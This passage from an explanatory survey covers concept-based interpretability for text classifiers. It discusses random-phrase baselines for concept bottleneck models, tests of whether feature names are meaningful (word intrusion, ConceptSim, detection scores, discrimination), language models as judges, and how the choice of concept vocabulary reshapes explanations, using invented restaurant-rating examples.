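P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, is a table that reverses the multiplication by P. A classifier that applies the weights W to the embedding gives the same answers if it applies WP⁺ to the scores instead. Random phrases work well for this because their embeddings tend to point in very different directions. Yan and colleagues also tried similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did better than random words when there were few of them, but worse when there were many, because their embeddings overlap.

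Fewer phrases are enough if the embeddings vary in only some directions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that m random scores can be enough for exact recovery if the embeddings vary in only m directions. For instance, 200 nonsense phrases could be enough for embeddings of 512 numbers that vary in only 200 directions. They also found that, on a dataset with 100 kinds of objects, several models with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

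Accuracy is also not enough to choose between two sensible vocabularies. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) asked GPT-3 for image concepts twice, which produced vocabularies of 4,523 and 4,380 concepts. Accuracy was 71.95% with the first and 71.89% with the second, but the explanations used noticeably different concepts and weights.

The algebra also applies to texts when the scores are similarities between embeddings, as they initially are in CB-LLM. Bhan and colleagues ran a related test with random importance scores, but every concept in it was still a sensible topic, so it did not test random words. A proper test would replace all the concepts with the same number of random phrases, score them in the same way and retrain the classifier. If accuracy hardly changes, it is weak evidence about the original concepts.

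### Hard scores and short lists

Hard scores make the embedding harder to recover. If the scores in the example become 1 when positive and 0 otherwise, the text gets 1 and 1, but so do many texts for which the classifier would give a different result. Two yes/no scores can distinguish only four groups of texts. With hundreds of random phrases, though, the pattern of ones and zeros could still reveal roughly where the embedding lies.

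Asking a language model for the answers gives stronger protection than rounding similarities, because nearly every answer about a nonsense phrase would be "no".

Hard scores require more concepts, because each score carries less information. AnyBottle needed 90 hard concepts instead of 34 soft ones to recognise ten kinds of everyday objects, and 335 instead of 166 for flowers, with similar accuracy in both cases.

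The choice of concepts matters more when the list is short. When Yan and colleagues picked eight bird descriptions at random from GPT-3's pool, accuracy was 7.0%, compared with 31.7% for eight chosen by their search. With 32 descriptions, accuracy was 40.6% for the random selection and 60.3% for the search.

A short list doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful either. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested models on pictures of single shapes, using only concepts for shape, colour and texture. One model identified the 36 kinds of objects almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced its learned final step with the correct rule, which labels an object a red striped square only if the model detects all three of those concepts. Accuracy fell to 4%, close to the 3% expected from guessing. On average, the model was right 85% of the time about whether a picture had a given concept. The learned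 final step had compensated for the errors, but the rule needs the shape, colour and texture all to be right.

Labels can also enter the scores during training. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examines an image system that assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in training images of those classes. A concept assigned to one class then acts as a code for that class, whatever its name. After the researchers replaced all the names with random ones such as "bird pizza", the system could still identify some birds correctly from one or two concepts. CB-LLM's correction also uses the labels to adjust the concept scores, so it has a similar weakness. Repeating its training with random concept names would show how much of its accuracy comes from the concepts and how much from the correction.

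## How can one test whether a concept name is meaningful and accurate?

A classifier whose concepts have names like "bird pizza" can still predict well, so the names need tests of their own. A name can go wrong in three ways:

- People understand it differently. "Authentic food" may mean traditional recipes to one diner and fresh ingredients to another.
- People agree on its meaning, but it picks out the wrong texts. A feature that is active only on complaints about food might have the name "mentions food".
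- It picks out many of the right texts for the wrong reason. Scores for "overpriced" may be high on complaints about prices only because they are high on all angry reviews.

Each fault needs a different test.

### Do people understand the name alike?

The simplest method is a rating study, in which people grade how clear a concept is. Much of the experience with such studies comes from topic models, programs that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Raters see a topic's top words and grade how well they go together, usually on a three-point scale, according to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021).

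Clarity ratings record whether people think they understand a concept. Everyone might rate "customer experience" as very clear, even if one rater is thinking of waiters and another of the booking website. Having raters separately decide which of the same texts the name applies to, and measuring their agreement with kappa, would reveal such differences. In the test of BC-LLM, clinicians rated relevance, which is separate from clarity. Two doctors can both find "complex medical history" relevant and still disagree about which patients have one.

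Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, replaced opinions with a task that has a right answer. In their word intrusion test, people see the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, in random order, and pick the word that doesn't belong. The intruder is improbable in this topic but common in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the words have no common theme, people guess, and one in six is right. The score is:

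share correct = people who pick the intruder ÷ people who answer

One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Eight participants saw these words mixed with an intruder, a word from outside the topic, and tried to pick it out. Seven chose "taxis", so at most one found the intruder.

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. The kind that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents scored worst when people tried to spot the intruders. Across all the models, better statistical fit tended to go with lower intrusion scores. This may be partly because the best-fitting kind is designed to capture related topics, so its intruders sometimes came from a topic close to the one on display and were harder to spot.

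*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between people and an automatic measure. The study gave philosophy students the intrusion test on topics from 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science and compared the results with coherence, a common score based on how often a topic's words occur near each other. The program with the highest coherence (0.72 to 0.80) had the lowest intrusion score (69%), while the program with the best intrusion score (90%) had a coherence of only 0.52 to 0.62. Intruders similar in meaning to the topic's words were harder to find, but correcting for this didn't change the ranking.

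Prouteau and colleagues also introduced a test for overlap between topics. Students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or from two similar ones. The program that did worst on the intrusion test did best on this one. Its topics were easy to tell apart, but the words within a topic often seemed unrelated. A vocabulary with little redundancy can therefore still be made up of concepts that are hard to interpret.

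For concepts that apply to whole texts, the intruder can be a text. For example, a tester might show people five reviews on which a feature is active and one on which it isn't. If they can't find the odd one out, the feature probably has no theme that a name could express. If they can, the feature has a theme, but its name may still be wrong.

### ConceptSim: measuring a common theme without people

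Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, propose an automatic measure of whether a concept's texts have a common theme. ConceptSim is the average similarity between the texts on which a concept is active:

1. Record the concept's value on every test text.
2. Split the values into a high and a low group, and count only the texts in the high group as active. This ignores small values that are mostly noise.
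3. Compute an embedding for each active text.
4. Average the cosine similarity over all pairs of active texts.

If three texts are active and the pairs have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, ConceptSim is 0.5. Texts are more alike in some datasets than in others, so ConceptSim also has a standardised version, in which 0 means that the active texts are no more alike than random ones.

They used it to test ClassifSAE, their sparse autoencoder for text classifiers, on news topics, film reviews and two sets of tweets. Depending on the classifier, ClassifSAE's 20 concepts had an average standardised score of 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Some of this difference may be because ClassifSAE's concepts were narrower. They were active on 8% to 10% of texts on average, compared with 18% to 45% for the ordinary autoencoder's concepts. A concept that is active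 on every text always scores 0, because its texts are the whole dataset.

ConceptSim also favours topics over style and attitude, because texts about football are alike in most respects, while sarcastic texts about football, taxes and pasta may share only their sarcasm. A feature that is active on both praise and criticism of waiters could score well, because embeddings often place the two close together. The formula doesn't include the concept's name, so changing the name from "cybersecurity" to "gardening" wouldn't change the score.

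### Does the name pick out the right texts?

In the detection test, a person or language model sees the concept's name and a series of new texts, and predicts for each text whether the concept is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this kind of test as standard. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built open-source software to name and test autoencoder features on a large scale (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). If a concept doesn't come from a feature, the predictions can be compared with careful human labels instead of the feature's values.

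Suppose a feature is active on 50 of 200 reviews and its name is "mentions food" (all the counts in this example are invented):

| | Name fits | Name doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 72 | 78 | 150 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Recall is the share of active texts that the name fits, here 48 / 50 = 0.96. Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that are active, here 48 / 120 = 0.40. High recall with low precision means the name is too broad. Reading the 72 reviews that fit the name but are not active might show that they praise the food or just list what the diner ordered, which would suggest a narrower name.

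| Name | Reviews it fits | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 120 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Complains about the food | 55 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Complains that the food was cold | 16 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

The middle name loses four active reviews but removes 61 false matches. The last name is too narrow and misses most of what the feature responds to.

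Published scores are hard to compare because researchers summarise such counts differently. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists studies that used recall, precision, F1, accuracy, correlation and several other measures. On the counts above, "mentions food" has a recall of 0.96, an accuracy of 0.63 and a correlation of 0.42. A study reporting only recall would make the name look nearly perfect. The research group EleutherAI points out a similar bias in simulation scoring, an older method in which a language model predicts the feature's value at every word. If a feature responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a model that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

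### Why the strongest examples hide the fault

Many researchers name a feature after reading only the texts that activate it most. Suppose the ten reviews that activate a feature most all complain about cold food. All three names in the table fit all ten, so a test on these reviews can't distinguish between them. The test also needs weakly active reviews, which could show that the name about cold food is too narrow, and inactive reviews, which could show that "mentions food" is too broad. The inactive reviews should mention food, in line with the advice on contrast texts in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*.

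Precision also depends on how common the feature is. "Mentions food" fits 72 of the 150 inactive reviews, or 48%. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive reviews, it would fit 48 active reviews and about 24 inactive ones, and precision would rise to 48 / 72 = 0.67. If the feature were active on only 1% of 10,000 reviews, the name would fit 96 of the 100 active reviews and about 4,750 of the others, and precision would be 0.02. Autoencoder features are often rare, so a balanced test can make a name look far more precise than it would be in use.

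Naming features from their strongest examples also encourages descriptions that list separate items. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used GPT5-mini to name 36,864 features from the 16 strongest examples of each, and reports no test of the names. One description covers file extensions, abbreviations such as the "M" in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". It may match all 16 examples, but a reader could hardly use it to predict another example.

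A language model can also write new texts that fit the name, rather than label existing ones, and the tester then checks how many activate the feature. If the name is "mentions food" and the model writes 20 varied sentences that mention food, but most leave the feature inactive, the name is too broad. This test works for rare features, which may have few natural examples, but it can't show that a name is too narrow, because every new text fits the name.

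### When many features share a name

A name can pass the detection test and still not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had named by hand in two small language models. The features had only 235 different names, and 82.1% of them shared a name with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. According to the experts' notes, some of these were active in different contexts, such as algebra or scientific writing, but the short name left this out.

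McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a name distinguishes a feature from others that tend to be active on the same texts. A judge sees the name and two texts, one that activates only the named feature and one that activates only another feature, and decides which fits the name better. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the named feature's text. For example, a restaurant vocabulary might have one feature that responds to waiting for a table and another that responds to waiting for the bill, both named "complains about waiting". If each is active on most complaints about waiting, the name fits both well, but its discrimination score would be about 0.5, the same as guessing. For the first feature, "complains about waiting for a table" would score close to 1.

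McCann hasn't tried the score with a language model as the judge, and estimates that this would take about 32 times as many judgements as the detection test. The 82.1% figure may also overstate the problem for concept vocabularies. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in two models, so some may represent the same property at different stages of processing. And if the final classifier uses the name's scores instead of the feature's values, two features with the same name become one concept. The vocabulary then loses the distinction between tables and bills, but the explanation remains accurate.

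Good detection scores don't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for properly trained autoencoders. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) also distinguishes the quality of a description from the validity of the feature. This matters less for predicting star ratings than for understanding a language model, because a name that fits reviews accurately can be useful whatever its origin.

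### Does the name measure the property it claims to?

Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires. A test of anxiety may give consistent results and still measure tiredness. They look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity, which is how well a measure matches the property it is meant to capture. "Overpriced", which ChatGPT proposed for negative Yelp reviews in CB-LLM, is a good concept to check in this way, because CB-LLM's correction sets the concept's score to zero on every positive training review, even if the review complains about prices.

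A measure has content validity if it covers all parts of the property and nothing else. For "overpriced", the parts might be high menu prices, small portions for the money and unexpected charges. "Expensive, but worth every penny" is a near miss that should get a low score, since the reviewer doesn't think the price was too high. Embedding similarity would probably give it a high score. A tester can write a few sentences for each part and each near miss, and check the scores.

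Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity is the absence of close agreement with measures of different ones. To check both, people could read 200 reviews and answer whether the writer thinks the price was too high. The correlations below are invented:

| Correlation with | Scores for "overpriced" | People's answers about price |
|---|---|---|
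| People's answers about price | 0.45 | – |
| Complaints about service | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Low star rating | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The "overpriced" scores agree only moderately with people's answers about price, so convergent validity is weak. Discriminant validity is worse, because the scores have a 0.85 correlation with low ratings, compared with 0.35 for people's answers. Some correlation is natural, since people who feel overcharged give fewer stars, but one this high means the scores mostly measure general dissatisfaction. A second check uses only negative reviews. If "overpriced" scores are no higher for reviews that complain about prices than for those that complain about rude waiters, the name is wrong, however well the concept predicts the rating.

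Agreement between two measures is more convincing when they work differently. Two language models may both treat "expensive" as a complaint, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

Editing texts gives more direct evidence because it changes one property at a time. Adding "and the bill was outrageous" to a happy review should raise the score for "overpriced", but changing a friendly waiter to a rude one should not. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that features that seem to represent reasoning may instead respond to cues that tend to accompany it. The paper tests this by inserting the suspected words into other texts. If adding "let me think" to a recipe activates the feature, "reasoning" is a poor name for it. The paper also uses a language model to look for counterexamples.

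### Can a language model be the judge?

People can check a few dozen names but not tens of thousands, so researchers often have a language model judge them. How well this tests a name depends on what the model's answers are compared with. In the detection test, the model uses a feature's name to predict the feature's values, and its predictions are compared with the actual values, which the model didn't produce. A wrong name will usually lead to wrong predictions, even if the same model wrote the name.

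When one model proposes a concept, scores the texts and then judges whether the scores are right, there is no outside check. Suppose that people find complaints about service in 20 of 100 reviews. The model finds them in the same 20 but also in 15 that complain only about prices. When it checks its work, it may approve all 35 because it still counts prices as part of service. Its precision would then appear to be 1, but measured against people's answers it is 20 / 35 = 0.57.

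*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a milder form of this problem affects published scores. Most systems name a feature by reading texts that activate it. SAEVerbalizer instead adds the feature's direction to the internal activations of a Gemma 3 language model trained on up to 48,000 examples to turn directions into names. The researchers compared its names with those on the public website Neuronpedia, which were based on activating texts. A second model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether each pair of names matched.

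| Features tested | Names that matched |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random features with good existing names | 52.3% |
| 1,000 random features, stricter selection | 56.1% |
| 200 features with low index numbers, stricter selection | 80.5% |

Before this training, Gemma 3 matched at most 2.5%, so the training clearly taught it something about the directions. But the judge also accepted names that were broader, narrower or closely associated. By that rule, "mentions food" would match "complains that the food was cold", although the two differ greatly in precision and recall.

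Qwen3-30B had also selected the features, keeping those whose existing names it rated good enough to serve as references. If it tends to accept vague names, some references will be vague, and vague answers will match them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a reference doesn't establish that a name is correct. Sometimes the new name is better. For a feature that is always strongest on the word "forever", the existing name was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever".

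Selection matters a great deal. The researchers read the strongest examples for each of 200 random features and found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. The existing name was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and an accurate name. All 200 came from a single layer of one model, so the share may be different elsewhere. The researchers also read 50 feature–name pairs that had passed Qwen3-30B's selection and found them generally sound, though they give no error rate.

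How well a model's judgements agree with people's depends on the concept. In Ludan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 agreed with students much more often on restaurant concepts than on fake-news concepts. Newer models are probably better at both, but a set of concepts with high average agreement can still include some that the model misunderstands. The model's answers also depend on the prompt's wording, which is one reason Le Bail and colleagues developed ConceptSim.

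One easy precaution is to use a judge model from a different developer, which is less likely to share the first model's mistakes, though models that learned from similar texts may still have some in common. Another is to shuffle the names between concepts and see how many wrong names the judge accepts. If a judge approves 90% of the real names but also 60% of the shuffled ones, its approval is much weaker evidence than the 90% suggests.

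Each important concept still needs a sample of human labels, and rare concepts need a larger sample than it might seem. Suppose that a model finds "mentions food poisoning" in 300 of 10,000 reviews. A person reads 50 of these and confirms 40, so precision is about 0.8 and about 240 of the 300 are right. The person then reads 50 of the other 9,700. If none mentions food poisoning, the estimated recall is 1. If just one does, the model missed an estimated 194 reviews, and the estimated recall falls to 240 / 434, or 0.55. Sampling most heavily from the rejected reviews that are most likely to be mistakes, such as those that mention feeling ill, is more efficient, but the recall estimate must then correct for the uneven sampling.

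## How does the choice of vocabulary determine the explanation?

Models that use different concept vocabularies can predict a rating about equally well but explain it differently. A concept's weight depends on which other concepts are in the vocabulary, so adding, removing or rewording one concept can change the weight of another.

### Four changes to a restaurant vocabulary

Suppose that star ratings follow this invented rule:

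rating = 2 × food + 1 × service + other things

Food and service are each standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.6, because a well-run restaurant tends to be good at both. The other things are unrelated to either. Given enough reviews, a linear regression on food and service gives weights of 2 and 1. The table shows how four changes to the vocabulary affect these weights.

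| Vocabulary | Weight of food | Weight of service | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and service | 2 | 1 | Food matters twice as much as service |
| Food only | 2.6 | – | Food matters even more |
| Food (listed twice) and service | 1 and 1 | 1 | No concept matters more than another |
| Food and "comments on the service" | 2.6 | 0 | Service doesn't matter |
| Food, service and "would recommend" | 0 | 0 | Neither food nor service matters |

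Leaving out service shifts part of its effect to food. Reviews that are one unit higher on food are on average 0.6 units higher on service, so the weight of food rises from 2 to 2 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. This shift is hard to detect from accuracy, because food alone accounts for 91% of the variation that the two concepts account for together. But the prediction can be far off for an individual diner. If the food was one unit above average and the service one unit below, the two concepts should add 2 − 1 = 1 star, but the model with only food adds 2.6.

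Omitting a concept can also reverse another concept's apparent effect. Suppose the rule is 2 × food − 1 × price, so high prices lower the rating, and expensive restaurants tend to have better food, again with a correlation of 0.6. If the vocabulary includes price but not food, the weight of price is −1 + 2 × 0.6 = +0.2, and the owner might conclude that diners like high prices.

In the third row, food appears twice, like "food quality" and "tastiness" in the elastic net example, and a light penalty on squared weights again splits the weight of 2 equally. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the general rule that each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the weight one would get alone. With three copies, each would have a weight of about 0.67, and service would move to the top of the ranking. The predictions stay the same, and the copies' weights still add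 up to 2, but only a reader who recognises the copies will know to add them.

"Comments on the service" merges praise and complaints, so it is as high for a charming waiter as for a rude one. If praise and complaints are equally common and equally strong, the higher and lower ratings cancel and the concept gets a weight of 0. The weight on food then rises to 2.6, as it did when service was missing. In practice, praise and complaints rarely balance exactly, so the merged concept usually gets a small weight whose sign depends on which is more common.

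"Would recommend" is a leaky concept. Suppose diners' willingness to recommend a restaurant follows their rating exactly. The regression compares diners who are equally willing to recommend it, and among them, better food doesn't go with a higher rating because the recommendation already reflects the food's effect. The model predicts perfectly, but an owner who wants to know why ratings have fallen learns only that fewer diners would recommend the restaurant. In one of the restaurant models by Ludan and colleagues, "customer recommendation" had the largest weight, so the smaller weights of the other concepts may understate how much they matter.

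### When an effect reverses between groups

A concept's effects can also cancel out when the concept is clear. Suppose "the meal took a long time" lowers the rating by one star at lunch, when people have to get back to work, and raises it by one star at dinner. If half the reviews are about lunch and half about dinner, the concept has no overall effect and a selector will discard it.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, by Paiheng Xu, Jing Liu and Wei Ai, addresses this problem. A covariate is a background fact about a text, such as the time of the meal, and the researcher decides which ones to include. The method follows the same steps as HypotheSAEs, except that the lasso also receives the product of each feature and each covariate:

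effect of a long meal = β + γ × dinner

The variable "dinner" is 1 for dinner and 0 for lunch. With β = −1 and γ = 2, the effect is −1 at lunch and +1 at dinner. The program keeps a feature if either β or γ is large, so it would keep this one.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 3,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress, which they sorted into two artificial collections. They put bills from before 2011 on five subtopics in collection A and those on five others in collection B. They swapped the two sets of subtopics for bills from 2011 onward. Each subtopic was therefore equally common in both collections overall, although the collections shared no subtopics within either period. The task was to recover five of the subtopics.

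| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reading sample texts | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 reading sample texts with their periods | 0.33 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.36 |
| Naming from randomly chosen texts | 0.38 |
| Lasso with products | 0.58 |
| Naming from texts chosen using the right answers | 0.79 |

The ordinary lasso did no better than chance. Adding the periods to the prompt didn't help GPT-4.1 much either, so the gain seems to come from the statistics and not just from having that information.

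The researchers built this reversal themselves, and they cite earlier work suggesting that such reversals are rare in practice. Their tests on real texts deal with a different problem, in which stronger patterns elsewhere in the data hide the comparison of interest. For these tests, they used a second method that subtracts each group's average from the features and the labels, leaving only differences within groups, and gives small groups more weight.

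One of the real datasets contains transcripts of maths lessons, with ratings of how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. The covariate was how well the class behaved. Seven of the ten concepts were essentially the same with both methods. The other three from the ordinary lasso included tidying away materials and enforcing routines, which are mostly about keeping order. The new method replaced them with checking on individual pupils, having pupils explain ideas to each other in small groups, and discussing units of weight. Two education researchers rated the three replacements 3.0 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 2.3 for the three original concepts. Each average comes from only six ratings, so the result is suggestive at best.

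For speeches in Congress, the researchers used a covariate for whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure, but procedural requests for unanimous consent still appeared on the new list. Including a background factor as a covariate therefore doesn't guarantee that its influence disappears from the explanation.

### The same texts with different vocabularies

The restaurant example shows that the choice of concepts can change an explanation, but not how much explanations differ in practice. The best evidence comes from studies that keep the texts fixed and change the concepts.

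Carlson reanalysed an experiment by Peter Andre and colleagues on how Americans explained the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Some participants read an expert's account that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day, they explained the inflation in their own words. Andre and colleagues coded the answers by hand for 16 causes. Carlson instead used about 5,400 features from a ready-made sparse autoencoder and had a language model name the ones that changed.

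| | 16 hand-coded causes | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Up 37.8 percentage points | Up by nearly the same amount |
| Energy | "Energy crisis" down 7.9 points | No energy feature down |
| War in Ukraine and foreign actors | – | Several features down |
| Greed, and Biden taking office | – | Up |

The vocabularies agree on the largest effect and differ on the smaller ones. With the hand-coded list, the expert's account seems to have pushed out one rival explanation, the energy crisis. Carlson's results suggest a broader shift from international causes to domestic ones, including some that were not in the account. No fall in energy features was detected, but this is weak evidence that talk of energy didn't fall. A test of 5,400 features needs a stricter threshold than a test of 16, and talk of energy may be divided among several features that each changed too little to meet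 it.

Carlson's second reanalysis used a study in which participants had to say why someone opposed defunding the police. Half of them saw a message showing that this person had first read an article on the subject. The original researchers compared phrases of up to three words and found that this group used words such as "article" and "convincing" more often. Carlson's feature for academic credentials and authority was nearly ten points more common in the same group. The original researchers had run a separate experiment to test whether the article's credibility mattered.

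Changing the vocabulary can reverse the sign of an association. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compares word lists for positive emotion on tweets from 1,208 US counties. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive words had lower life satisfaction in surveys, with a correlation of −0.21. A list limited to less ambiguous words correlated positively with life satisfaction. Both lists are meant to measure positive emotion, so someone who read only the concept's name would draw opposite conclusions from the same tweets, depending on which list was used.

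Results on images are similar. *UFO* (2023) varied how faithful and how understandable explanations of scene classifiers had to be, and found that the ten most important concepts overlapped little across the resulting explanations.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the names, because the scoring often changes too. In the inflation study, people scored one vocabulary and an autoencoder scored the other. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) kept 13 concepts fixed, including sentiment, uncertainty and climate risk, and had seven language models score the same calls between company managers and investors. The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.52. In later analyses, the weights changed in size and sometimes in sign depending on which model's scores the researchers used, so the same vocabulary can lead to different explanations.

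### What is the explanation about?

Whether the weight of 2.6 for food is a mistake depends on what it is supposed to explain. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss a similar question for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among a model's inputs. The two main ways to calculate these values can give different answers when inputs are correlated. One describes the model better, and the other describes the data better, so the researchers argue that the choice should depend on the application. An explanation made of concepts can describe the labels, an existing model, or a model that uses only the named concepts.

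An owner who asks why diners give low ratings wants an explanation of the labels. The figure of 2.6 correctly describes how ratings differ between reviews with better and worse food, but it overstates what a better chef would achieve, since hiring one wouldn't improve the waiters. Collecting more reviews makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2. Adding service to the vocabulary corrects it, though the owner can't be sure nothing else is missing.

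When explaining an existing model, changing the vocabulary changes the description but not the model. Suppose a company uses a classifier that computes 2 × food and ignores service. A description whose vocabulary contains only service will give it a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. This description predicts the classifier's output fairly well, yet changing a rude waiter to a friendly one in the text has no effect on the output. Two descriptions that disagree about the result of such an edit can't both be right, so editing texts is a way to choose between them. The choice of example texts matters here too, as it did for Ramaswamy and colleagues' scene classifier.

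When a model uses only the named concepts, changing the vocabulary creates a new model with its own predictions. If the model contains food but not service, it adds exactly 2.6 for each unit of food, and the explanation is accurate as long as the score carries no hidden information. The diner who had good food and poor service gets a rating 1.6 stars lower from the model with both concepts than from the model with food alone. Each model's explanation is correct, but treating either one as a fact about diners would require further evidence.

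*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies this third approach to language models by fixing the library of concepts before training. Separate training runs produce different weights but share the same concepts, method of calculating contributions and definition of a concept's absence. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but comparing them can't show whether another library would have produced a different explanation, because every run uses the library chosen beforehand.

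### Who decides what has a name?

Whoever writes the vocabulary decides which reasons can appear in an explanation. When a language model writes it, the model's training partly determines that choice. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) measured how much this varies across models. They gave eight models the same 15 interviews from each of six workplace surveys and had each model write a codebook for every survey.

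GPT-4.1 averaged 15 concepts per codebook and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. For workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate concepts for working hours, what causes the workload, protected time and recovery, stress or energy, and whether the work is sustainable overall. GPT-4.1 had three concepts: how intense and sustainable the work is, how tasks are prioritised and allocated, and how often people have to switch between them. A manager explaining why staff resign could point directly to a lack of time to recover only with Claude's list, and to constant switching between tasks only with GPT-4.1's.

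The models also differed in which concepts they gave ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. On a survey about employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them to 15 of its 16 concepts, while DeepSeek gave them to none of its 27. Haiku's codebook can therefore record that an employee is somewhat dissatisfied, but DeepSeek's can record only whether a subject comes up. Each model wrote one codebook per survey, so some of these differences may be chance. Tamme and colleagues also had no human codebook for comparison, so their results show that the choice of model matters but not which model chose best.

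*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield et al., 2026) compared concepts proposed by language models with those found by human coders. Three Black women had coded interviews with 21 Black men who survived gun violence, and two small Llama models from 2024 proposed concepts for the same interviews. Averaged over 118 experiments, the proposals covered 71% of the coders' final concepts. Only 10% of the proposals matched anything the coders had found, although some of the others may have been ideas the coders missed.

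The best and worst lists all included masculinity and violence in the community, but only the best ones covered why a dispute had started and how the men's behaviour changed after they were injured. When a program grouped the proposals into broader themes, they matched the human concepts less well. For example, one version placed masculinity in a group the model had named "Racial profiling and police bias". The paper also reports that the models' safety restrictions caused "substantial narrative erasure". Larger models would probably do better, but any model that avoids describing violence will leave gaps in a vocabulary about violence.

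Human-made lists also have gaps. CEBaB's list has no concept for price, and the 16 hand-coded causes of inflation missed some of the changes that Carlson found. But a research team can record its reasons for a list, and readers can dispute them. A language model's biases are harder to examine, and if many researchers use the same model, their vocabularies may share the same gaps.

A gap also limits what users can correct. In the first section's example, the model still classified the review as positive after the reviewer complained about the bill. A user who knows that the review is negative can't correct the price score because the model doesn't have one. The user could instead change food from +1 to −1, which is enough to make the prediction negative. The label would be right, but the explanation would give the food as a reason, even though the reviewer called the pasta superb. Corrections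 like this may also mislead anyone who later uses them to retrain the model.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words can't fill some gaps because people and machines have different concepts, so they propose inventing new ones. In two demonstrations, they taught a language model one new word for controlling answer length and another for getting more varied answers. A useful new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. New words may be necessary for concepts that only a machine uses, but the missing concept in the restaurant example already has a name.

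### Can several vocabularies be right?

Explanations depend on the vocabulary, but more than one vocabulary can be correct. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, treats the freedom to choose a vocabulary as an advantage. For instance, students may need familiar concepts, while a doctor checking for melanoma needs medical ones. The four definitions of "protest" that Halterman and Keith compare are equally valid in the same sense.

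Some vocabularies really are different descriptions of the same thing. Food and service could be replaced by two other concepts, "overall quality" (food + service) and "food better than service" (food − service). The rule for ratings then becomes:

2 × food + 1 × service = 1.5 × overall quality + 0.5 × food better than service

Every prediction is the same, and anyone can calculate either pair of scores from the other. A practical test of whether two vocabularies are equivalent is to try to predict each one's scores from the other's on new texts. The vocabulary with only food fails this test because no calculation can recover the service score from the food score when their correlation is only 0.6.

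This may partly explain why some sparse autoencoder features change between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 features. Eighty had their own independent directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane, where many sets of directions can describe the same points. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while each of the 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing, even though the runs tended to find similar planes.

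A low number of matching features is weak evidence that two vocabularies contain different information. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched the other's. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Equal performance doesn't show that two vocabularies contain the same information either, since they can be about equally accurate while missing different things.

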